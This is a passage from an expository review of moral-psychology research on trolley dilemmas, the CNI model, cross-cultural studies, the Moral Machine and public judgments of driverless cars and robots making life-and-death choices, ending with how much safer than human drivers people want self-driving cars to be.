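- Ben: C = 0.2, N = 0, I = 0.5, which gives 0.2 + (0.8 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.6
- Maya: C = 0, N = 0.2, I = 0.25, which gives 0 + (1 × 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.6

All three accept the sacrifice 60% of the time, so an ordinary trolley study would describe them as equally utilitarian, but their answers to the other versions are very different.

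| Share of cases in which each would act | Ana | Ben | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the student to stop a deadly virus | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Kill the student to stop stomach cramps | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Save the student and risk spreading cramps | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Save the student and risk spreading a deadly virus | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Maya would kill the student as readily to prevent cramps as to prevent deaths. A researcher can work out each person's scores from the table. Ana is 50 points more willing to kill when the virus is deadly, so her C is 0.5. When acting would do more good than harm, she is also 30 points more willing to save the student than to kill her. Norms can affect only the half of her answers that consequences don't decide, so her N is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Real answers never fit exactly, so researchers look for the scores that fit them best.

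Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants in all. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, as one would expect, but also less sensitive to consequences, so trolley answers alone would clearly be misleading about them.

The switch and footbridge cases also measure different mixtures of sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to moral norms (N). Among 702 people in Poland, C was more closely related to answers about the switch, and N to answers about the footbridge.

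When researchers ask "would you do it?" instead of "is it acceptable?", norms influence people's answers less and the preference for inaction influences them more. In a standard trolley case, these two changes can cancel out, so the wording can appear to make no difference.

People who reflect more are more sensitive to consequences, as Greene's account predicts, but they are also more sensitive to norms, and the link with norms is stronger. This is especially hard to reconcile with his account, because if respect for norms came only from an automatic emotional reaction, reflection should not increase it. Gawronski and Ng conclude that the dual-process account is at best incomplete.

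Some critics of the CNI model found that participants often disagree with its designers about which option has the better consequences or which norm applies. Gawronski, who helped create the model, and Ng answer that the scores describe patterns of answers, not what people were thinking. This defends the calculation, but it makes C harder to interpret as a measure of how much someone cares about consequences. The model also can't estimate the other two scores for someone who always follows the consequences, because there are no answers left to estimate them from.

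### Accepting harm and caring about strangers

Willingness to sacrifice one person for five is only a small part of utilitarianism. The theory also requires people to give a stranger's welfare as much weight as their own, which most find much harder. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates acceptance of harming some people to help a larger number (instrumental harm) from concern for everyone's welfare, however distant they are (impartial beneficence). Its questionnaire measures instrumental harm with statements such as that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. A statement measuring impartial beneficence is that a person must give up a leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life.

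In the general public, attitudes toward impartial beneficence and instrumental harm are largely unrelated. People with more empathy tend to score higher on the first and lower on the second.

Answers to trolley dilemmas reflect people's acceptance of harm more than their impartial concern for others. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) gave both the dilemmas and this questionnaire to people in 45 countries. Ratings of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with instrumental harm, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial beneficence. Instrumental harm therefore accounts for 16% to 20% of the variance in the ratings, and impartial beneficence for at most 4%.

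Conway, Greene and colleagues (2018) reply that utilitarian answers do reflect concern for the greater good once researchers use a forerunner of the CNI model to separate that concern from a weak aversion to harm. The two positions can be reconciled. Concern for the greater good may well be one source of the answers, but the raw answers are a poor measure of it, because somebody who approves of pushing the man may still be unwilling to give up anything for a stranger.

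### The same order in many countries

Thomson wrote that everybody she had asked thought it wrong to push the man off the bridge, but much larger samples are less unanimous. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to all three cases from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study dilemmas about driverless cars. At least 200 people took part in each country.

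| Case | Agent needs the victim's body to stop the trolley | Agent pushes the victim | Chose the sacrifice, average across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. The loop case helps to separate the two features because it adds only one of them. Support falls by 9 points when the agent needs the victim's body, and by another 21 when he also has to push. This division is rough, since many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is a means or a side effect. Still, the 9-point drop suggests that Thomson was right that the extra piece of track makes little difference to most people.

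The percentages are less reliable than the order. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations find cases like the footbridge more acceptable. The finding that half of these visitors would push the man therefore does not show that half of all people would.

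Bago and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They recruited 27,502 people to rate the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), so their results are not comparable with the percentages above. Some participants read cases in which the agent uses his own strength against the victim, while others read cases in which he uses a mechanism, such as a switch that opens a trapdoor. Personal force lowered the ratings in all three groups of countries, by about 0.6 points in the Western group, 0.9 in the Eastern and 1.1 in the Southern.

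Greene had earlier found that Americans object to personal force mainly when the agent also intends the harm as a means. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western group but reached no firm conclusion in the other two, where their samples were too small. They needed 1,800 people in each group for this test but had 323 in the Eastern group and 690 in the Southern.

The samples shrank because the researchers left 81% of the participants out of the main analysis. Many had failed attention checks, and more than half already knew about dilemmas of this type. The effect of personal force also appeared when the researchers included everyone, so the exclusions did not create it. But it's hard to find people with internet access who haven't already heard of the trolley problem.

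*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), an earlier online study of 659 people in Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada, found much the same pattern. Both Russian and Western participants judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it.

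Awad and colleagues infer that basic mental processes, not local customs, explain the shared order. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they give no evidence for this inference. Most cultures could instead teach similar rules about violence because every society has to control it. Overall support does vary by country and is higher in the United States than in China or Japan.

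### Why people trust those who refuse

Reputation may explain some of that variation. In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) ran five studies in which participants learned how other people had answered sacrificial dilemmas. Participants saw those who refused the sacrifice as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more with money in economic games. The researchers suggest that refusing signals trustworthiness, because someone who won't harm one person even to save five others seems unlikely to harm a friend when doing so would benefit more people. A habit of refusing could therefore have helped our ancestors attract partners, although experiments on living people can't show that it evolved for this reason.

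Most other experiments have agreed. In a series that Gawronski and Ng describe, participants thought of someone they considered exceptionally moral and guessed how that person would answer a set of dilemmas. They expected this person to be more sensitive to norms than an average person, but had no consistent expectation about the person's sensitivity to consequences or preference for inaction.

If refusing the sacrifice protects a reputation, people should refuse more often where a bad reputation is harder to escape. Awad and colleagues tested this with a measure of relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, support for the sacrifice was higher where relational mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The association remained after the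 researchers controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism.

However, it came mostly from differences among Asian countries, and countries differ in many ways that no such analysis can cover. Researchers had also shown the effect on trust only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high and the pressure should be weakest. Even if the explanation is right, it leaves open whether people in less mobile societies object more to the sacrifice or are just more careful about saying they would accept it.

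### Imagined trolleys and real choices

Hardly anyone will ever have to decide whether to push a man in front of a trolley. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, argue that such cases are a poor guide to moral judgment in general because people often find them funny, the situations are unlike the moral problems people actually face, and they may not trigger the same mental processes as those problems.

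One remedy is to use more realistic stories. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that the CNI dilemmas are based on real events, including the 2014 dispute over whether to bring an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (2022) reports that participants found dilemmas based on historical events more realistic than trolley cases and were more engaged in them. Greater realism and engagement do not show that people would act as they say they would.

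Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested that directly. Some participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a painful electric shock, and pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked, but the participants did not know this. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. The refusal rate was therefore about twice as high in the imagined situation (34%) as in the real one (16%).

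The participants had also answered a set of ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. Their answers did not predict who pressed the button, but they were related to how people thought and felt about the decision.

This is good evidence against using trolley answers to forecast what a particular person will do, but weaker evidence that the answers are unrelated to behaviour. Each participant made only one real choice, which is a noisy measure, and so few people refused that there was little variation to predict. A painful shock to a mouse is also very different from the death of a person, and someone could consistently accept the first and reject the second.

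Natalie Gold and her colleagues found a gap in the same direction with human beneficiaries. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes their experiment, in which participants' decisions changed a real donation to an orphanage in Uganda. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost meals instead of five children. More people did so than said they would act in a standard trolley case. But the two cases also differed in their victims and stakes, so realism may not explain the gap.

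In another pair of experiments, reported in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved the structure of a trolley problem to a more familiar setting. Earlier studies had found that people's judgments depend on the role of the person who has to decide. This effect reversed when participants judged imagined cases in the familiar setting. The reversal is a more serious problem than a change in the percentage who act, because researchers rely on comparisons between cases even when they distrust the percentages themselves.

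Dilemma answers did predict behaviour in a study by Gawronski and Ng that measured both more thoroughly. In it, 543 Americans answered a full set of CNI dilemmas, then tried to predict 70 coin tosses and could lie about how many they got right. People who were more sensitive to norms lied less, whether the money went to themselves or to charity. Sensitivity to consequences did not predict lying for charity, though the researchers had expected it to. Lying about coins is a minor offence, but the result suggests that some of the earlier failures came from relying on one dilemma and one action.

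In a reply to the mouse experiment, Plunkett and Greene (2019) argue that trolley dilemmas are best at revealing how moral thinking works, and that predicting behaviour was never their main purpose. The dilemmas leave out real-life complications, much as a physicist studying gravity rolls a ball down a smooth ramp to reduce friction. Foot noted that in real life the man on the track might survive, but she deliberately set this uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether intention matters in itself.

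The defence works for some claims. If people object more to pushing a man than to dropping him through a trapdoor, and the cases are otherwise alike, personal force affects their judgment of those cases, however odd the story. Physicists can apply what they learn on the ramp elsewhere because they know how to put friction back into the calculation, but psychologists have no such formula for the complications of real life. Gold's result shows that a familiar setting can reverse an effect as well as change its size.

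Trolley cases usually leave out uncertainty, among other complications. Gawronski and Ng report four experiments with 1,100 people in Britain, in which some participants read that the outcomes of an act "will" happen and others that they "might". Those who read "might" were less sensitive to consequences, but their sensitivity to norms and their preference for inaction did not reliably differ. Of all the influences studied with the CNI model, uncertainty had by far the largest effect on sensitivity to consequences. A trolley case in which five people will certainly die may therefore exaggerate how much the number of lives at stake matters to people when they judge a new technology, whose benefits and disasters are uncertain.

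## Judging machines that decide who is harmed

Since about 2015, psychologists have used driverless cars, and robots in similar positions, to find out whether people judge a sacrifice differently when a machine makes it. In the trolley problem, a person at a switch has a few seconds to decide and will almost certainly never face the choice again. A company that programs a driverless car, by contrast, decides long before any accident, its decision applies to every car it sells, and its own customers may be among those killed.

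### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 Americans in all. In the first, 76% said that it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but support became strong once it would save five or more.

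People answered differently when the researchers asked what they would buy. In one survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths, and 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Most participants still thought the sacrifice was moral. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for the participant's own car.

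Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride although everyone would do better if nobody did. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 million people who all ride and walk equally often, and ten times a year a car there must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Each person's yearly chance of dying this way depends on their own car and on everyone else's.

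| | Everyone else's cars minimise deaths | Everyone else's cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Own car protects its passenger | Almost 0 | 10 in a million |

A buyer's risk is one in a million lower in the protective car, whatever other people drive. But if every buyer chooses the protective car for this reason, everyone's risk is ten in a million instead of one in a million.

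Governments often solve such problems by law, as when they require vaccinations for schoolchildren, but the participants didn't want that here. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, their average agreement with enforcing it by law was only about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. In the invented country, the law would save 90 lives a year. If driverless cars of either kind also prevented 900 ordinary road deaths a year, delaying them by one year would lead to 900 deaths, as many as the law would prevent in ten years.

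The gap between approving and buying appeared in several of the surveys, but its size in a real market is much less certain. Respondents stated their preferences about a product that nobody could buy in 2015, just after imagining their own death or a relative's. A real buyer may think about price and never consider the ten pedestrians in the survey scenario, and people who hail a driverless taxi don't choose its programming. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that early attitudes toward a new public issue might not last.

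### The Moral Machine

An accident might involve children, old people or someone crossing against the light, not just ten pedestrians and one passenger, and the possible combinations run into the millions. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) tried to cover these combinations using the website whose visitors also answered the three trolley cases described earlier. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about driverless cars.

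In each case, the car must kill one of two groups of one to five characters. It kills one group if it stays on course and the other if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 cases. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six attributes: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and number. In all of them, the software also picks at random which group survives if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

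This randomisation makes the effect of each attribute easy to estimate. For age, the researchers compare how often visitors spared the young with how often they spared the old, averaging over everything else that varied. The difference, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always dies, the two shares add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

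Different patterns of choice can produce nearly the same average. Suppose visitors spared the young 85% of the time when the young were crossing legally and 64% of the time when they were jaywalking. The separate effects would be 0.70 and 0.28, and if both situations came up equally often, the average would again be 0.49. The average would also be about the same if half the visitors always spared the young and the other half clicked at random.

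Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fitter people and people of higher status, but less strongly. They had only a weak preference for keeping the car on course. Trolley studies often find more reluctance to act, but a moving car has to go somewhere, so staying on course may not feel like doing nothing. Visitors also had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. They were not asked to picture themselves or their families in the car, so this result does not show which cars they would buy.

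Among the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves, no difference in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those from countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. These are correlations between countries, and Awad and colleagues don't claim to know their causes.

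As in the trolley study, visitors chose to take part, and even 40 million answers do not make them typical of the public. Awad and colleagues accept this, but reply that representative samples in so many countries would have been almost impossible to recruit, and that the country differences match cultural groupings known from other surveys. This match is good evidence that people were not clicking at random, but people who never visit such a site may still differ from its visitors in every country.

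The forced choice is a more serious problem. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so. If she clicks at random or follows a rule such as "always go straight", her answers add nothing to the age effect. But if she has even a slight preference for saving the child, the website records the same click as it would from someone who wants the software to take age into account. For a 2020 reply in *Nature*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose to treat the two groups equally, and most did. The Moral Machine is therefore better evidence of whom people would save if they had to choose than of which distinctions they want cars to make.

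The law may not allow some of these distinctions. In 2017, a German ethics commission put human life above animal life, as the visitors did, but ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz point out that several countries prohibit both discrimination and "offsetting" one life against another, which would count against even the preference for saving more people. Awad and colleagues think the German rules leave open the possibility of acting on that preference. They expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult, though they do not argue that governments must follow public opinion.

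### Robots and people at the same switch

Neither project mainly examined whether people hold machines to different standards, though Bonnefon and colleagues did compare human drivers with algorithms in one survey. People thought self-sacrifice was about equally moral in both cases. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues had tested for a difference in 2015 with a story about a runaway mine train. Four miners will die unless whoever is at the switch diverts the train, which will then kill a fifth. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that an advanced repair robot was.

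*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that people expected a robot to sacrifice one miner to save others more than they expected a repairman to, and that they judged the repairman less severely than the robot for doing nothing. The paper also describes more than 80 experiments on other situations, in which people seemed to judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

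Malle's group has since reported thirteen studies of the dilemma that revise the earlier findings. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reviews this work and notes that people hold humans and robots to similar norms about what to do at the switch. But people still blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Perhaps they can imagine how hard it would be to kill someone, so they make allowances for a person who can't do it.

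In other dilemmas, people hold humans and machines to different norms. When saving the group requires using the victim as a means, more people think a robot should do this than think a human should. When sharing out something scarce, people are more likely to want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. This second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want machines to be utilitarian.

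In the mine-train case, the utilitarian choice is also the only one in which the robot acts. The experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* therefore asked 3,752 people about rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. People may have expected the robot in the mine to act because they thought a machine built to help should not stand idle, rather than because they wanted it to save the most lives.

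### Whether a machine should decide at all

People can have a view about what a robot at the switch should do and still object to a robot making the decision. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested for this objection in nine studies. In the first, they told about 240 Americans and Canadians that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half that a computer program would. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was acceptable for the driver or the program to decide, without describing an accident or choosing a victim. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology.

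The aversion extended to decisions about parole, medical treatment and military strikes. It persisted even when participants read that the decision had turned out well, so it did not depend on expecting machines to make worse decisions. Bigman and Gray suggest that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both reason and feel, and that machines seem to fall short on both. Participants who saw less of a mind in the machine were also less willing to let it decide.

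The researchers' attempts to reduce the aversion only partly support this account. People were more accepting when the machine only advised a human, and when its greater expertise was made very obvious. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not help, although it should have if the machine's apparent lack of feeling were an important cause of the aversion.

People can distrust an AI even when it only gives advice. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser. They trusted both AI and human advisers less when the advice was utilitarian.

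### Asking directly and indirectly

Bigman and Gray asked people directly whether machines should make moral decisions. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) compared this approach with an indirect one in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* Their first experiment had 529 participants, mostly students at seven universities in Asia and South America.

Each participant read 15 cases in which a driver had already chosen to hit one set of people and spare another. They rated the decision from one star (total disagreement) to five (total agreement). Some rated only human drivers, some only autonomous cars, and a third group rated both. If people were biased against AI, they would rate the cars lower than the humans for the same decisions, so the study could test for bias without asking participants what they thought of AI.

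The cars averaged 0.10 stars more than the humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.27, so even a small bias against AI is unlikely.

Each participant then rated one general statement about either autonomous cars or experienced drivers, such as "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions." On this statement, the cars scored 0.66 stars lower than the drivers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

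Caro-Burnett and Kaneko suspected that people answer such general questions partly on behalf of society, so they prepared three wordings of the statement. The gap between responses about cars and responses about humans differed with the wording.

| Wording of the statement | Rating of autonomous cars compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| No perspective specified | −0.80 |
| "According to your personal opinion", regardless of society | −0.38 |
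| "According to society", regardless of your opinion | −0.82 |

If the general answer is a weighted average of the personal and the social one, the weight on society, λ, satisfies

−0.80 = (1 − λ)(−0.38) + λ(−0.82).

With unrounded figures, λ is 0.96. This estimate differs reliably from zero, but it is too imprecise to show that people who answered the general question were reporting almost entirely what they thought society would accept, as 0.96 would imply. It also depends on the assumption that the wording has no effect on ratings of human drivers.

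The social explanation can't account for the whole discrepancy, because people still rated the cars 0.38 stars lower when asked for their personal opinion. A simpler explanation is that the two methods measure different things. People judge whether a decision was right when they respond to the cases, and who should be allowed to make such decisions when they respond to the statements. A patient can agree with a stranger's diagnosis and still not want strangers diagnosing people. On this reading, the indirect method shows that the aversion doesn't affect judgments of particular choices, not that it is unreal.

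Later experiments fit this reading. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that people who knew exactly how a driving dilemma had turned out still found AI a less acceptable decision-maker than a human. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that people in the switch case cared more about who made the decision than about the decision itself, and disliked leaving it to AI. But in the footbridge case, people objected to the sacrifice whether a human or an AI chose it.

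Caro-Burnett and Kaneko also tested whether the way a government introduces the technology affects how people rate it. In a second experiment, 563 people in four countries rated only autonomous cars. First, some voted in a mock referendum that AI always won, and others read that the government had already allowed the cars to make ethical decisions. News of the change raised the ratings in Japan and the United States and lowered them in Bolivia and India. The researchers attribute this to differences in the quality of political institutions, but four countries are too few to establish that. More usefully, they found that among people who opposed the change, those who had been able to vote rated the cars' decisions higher, while those who had only been told rated them lower.

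### When the programmer comes into view

A robot's choice at a switch is also its programmer's choice, but most of these experiments barely mention the programmer. In August 2025, Chen and Xie gave 1,002 American adults the mine-train case in four versions. The first two had a repairman or a robot at the switch, as in Malle's study. In the third, participants judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the fourth, they judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

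| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People supported the repairman's choice and the first robot's about equally, as one would expect from Malle's later studies and the Hiroshima ratings. Mentioning the engineers lowered support for the robot's choice by 9 or 10 points, and chance alone would rarely produce drops that large (p = 0.029 and 0.008). The share of people who said the engineers should program the sacrifice was also 13 points lower than the share who said the robot should make it when engineers weren't mentioned (p = 0.001).

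Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they can see the human design behind a machine. The comparison with the repairman is less clear. Support for the sacrifice was 8 points lower when people were asked what the engineers should do than when they were asked what the repairman should do (p = 0.058), and 5 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.23). The experiment is therefore better evidence that people react to a mention of programmers, and weaker evidence that they hold programmers to a higher standard than a person at the scene. A clear majority approved of the sacrifice in every version.

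People didn't always answer the two questions the same way. Of the 333 people who called the sacrifice impermissible, 89 still said it should happen. They may have felt that every choice was wrong and that this one was the least bad. A survey with only one of the questions could not identify this group.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect of mentioning engineers. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a policy, since a repairman makes one decision while engineers write a rule for every similar case in future. Or people may object to giving a machine the job at all. When participants explained their judgments in writing, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly said that robots should not make such decisions, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without engineers. But only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers said this, even though support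 on the question of what should be done was lowest in that version. An objection to delegation alone therefore can't easily explain the result. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the written answers and treat this analysis as exploratory. A direct test would compare engineers who write a standing rule with engineers who operate the switch remotely once.

These results complicate a common aim in AI research, making machines behave as people think they should. People's views about what a human should do, what a machine should do and what a designer should make it do can all differ. Chen and Xie call the choice among them the alignment target problem. A carmaker could program its cars in line with how people judge the machine, then find that the public judges the same rule more harshly after a fatal crash, when press coverage turns to the engineers.

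### Whether cars need trolley cases

Several philosophers and psychologists think that dilemmas are the wrong way to study driverless cars. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point to three differences between programming a car and standing at the switch in a trolley case. Many people take part in the programming, and they have time to weigh many considerations. They may be legally responsible for the results, whereas readers of trolley cases are told to ignore legal responsibility. They also have to deal with risks and uncertainties, while the person at the switch knows exactly who will die.

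Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the cases rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. The car must have too little control to avoid a collision, but enough to choose whom it hits. He also thinks the cases look for a moral answer where a political one is needed, since people who disagree about ethics still have to share the roads. De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argue that a real car would hardly ever face such a dilemma, would struggle to recognise one, and probably could not carry out its choice, so engineers should concentrate on avoiding collisions.

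Bonnefon, Awad and their colleagues had anticipated the objection that such dilemmas are rare. Bonnefon and colleagues write that with millions of cars on the road, unlikely events are bound to happen, and that the software needs a rule for them even if they never do. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such dilemmas, partly because those who die can't report them. This reply is correct but limited, because "brake hard and stay in lane" is also a rule, and a company can adopt it without asking anyone whether a car should spare a jogger over a doctor.

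A better reply, from Awad and colleagues, is that cars distribute risk even when nobody has to die. A driverless car might pass between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry. If it keeps close to the cyclist, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing its passenger and a 6 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist. If it moves half a metre towards the lorry, those chances become 2 and 3 in 100 million. No single trip looks like a dilemma, because a death is so unlikely. But over a billion such trips, the first position kills 10 passengers and 60 cyclists, and the second kills 20 passengers and 30 cyclists. Whoever sets the car's position in the lane has chosen between those outcomes, even if they didn't think of it as an ethical decision.

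That example shows that the ethical problem is real and common, but not that answers to trolley cases solve it. Both car projects told participants exactly who would die, which both teams acknowledge is unrealistic. In the experiments with the CNI model, people gave less weight to consequences when outcomes were uncertain, so someone who would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians may not want the car to move towards the lorry.

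Some researchers have therefore turned to ordinary traffic. Himmelreich suggests studying how a car should approach a crossing with poor visibility or turn across oncoming traffic, because cars do these things constantly and a small software change affects many people. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, propose using virtual reality to present low-stakes situations that also vary the driver's character and intentions, which trolley cases leave out. De Freitas and colleagues propose keeping the diagnostic purpose of the dilemmas but pursuing it through practical tests of a car's common sense, as part of a driving test for machines.

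Krügel and Uhl (2024) put the approach into practice in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showing a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asking how an autonomous car should drive. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, and did not simply choose whatever made a collision least likely. These are still stated preferences, but they suggest that the social dilemma may be milder on ordinary roads, where protecting others exposes a passenger to a little extra risk rather than certain death.

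## How safe people want machines to be, compared with humans

A government that licenses driverless cars has to decide how often they may crash, even if it never decides whom they should save in a dilemma. In surveys, most people want the cars to be much safer than human drivers, although replacing drivers with cars that were only slightly safer would save lives on average.

### The multiples people ask for

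Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, measured how much safer people want self-driving vehicles to be without asking them for a number. They randomly assigned 499 people in China to judge either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Both groups saw the same series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easy each was to accept. More people accepted the lower rates, so the researchers fitted a curve for each kind of vehicle to estimate the rate that a given share of the group, such as half, would accept. Dividing the rate for human driving by the rate for self-driving shows how many times as safe self-driving vehicles would have to be.

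In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and extended the analysis to less serious crashes.

| Harm | Multiple of human safety, South Korea | Multiple of human safety, China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The multiples are more informative than the death rates used to calculate them. Half of the Korean participants would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half the participants would accept. Yet the participants evidently still travelled by road, since interviewers found them in places such as bus stations and shopping malls. The 2019 paper also suggests a stricter standard of about a hundred times safer than current traffic, but that figure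 depends on the death rates people said they would accept, which their own travel contradicts.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) first surveyed 1,745 Americans about the minimum safety they would require before accepting a ride. Some answered for a driverless Uber or Lyft, and others for a human driver whose record they could check. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. In a later experiment with 1,925 Americans, participants on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

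### Believing oneself a better driver

Part of this demand could come from people's belief that they drive more safely than average. Suppose that human drivers in a country kill 40,000 people a year, and that driverless cars are 10% safer. Replacing every driver would save 4,000 lives a year. But a woman who believes her own risk is half the average would think the car more dangerous than her own driving. If the average risk is 100, she puts her own at 50 and the car's at 90, an increase of 80%. For her to consider the car as safe as her own driving, it would have to halve the average risk.

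Someone who puts her risk at a fraction *s* of the average driver's would expect a self-driving car to lower that risk only if it were more than 1/*s* times as safe as the average driver. The median respondent in Shariff and colleagues' first survey thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That makes *s* 0.34, so the car would have to be about three times as safe as the average driver. A person could therefore reject a car that would save thousands of lives without disliking machines or caring little about other people.

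Her belief may even be true. In a group of 100 drivers, ten reckless ones might have 11 crashes each and the other ninety one each. The average is two, so those ninety are right to think they have half the average risk. Cars that are 10% safer than average would cut the total from 200 crashes to 180, but they would raise the rate for each of the ninety from 1 to 1.8.

Percentile ranks avoid this complication, because no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. When Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, and many of them must have been wrong.

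The woman's calculation also covers only her own car. She would benefit if reckless drivers switched, because they hit other people, so she could consistently refuse to buy the car and still want the government to license it.

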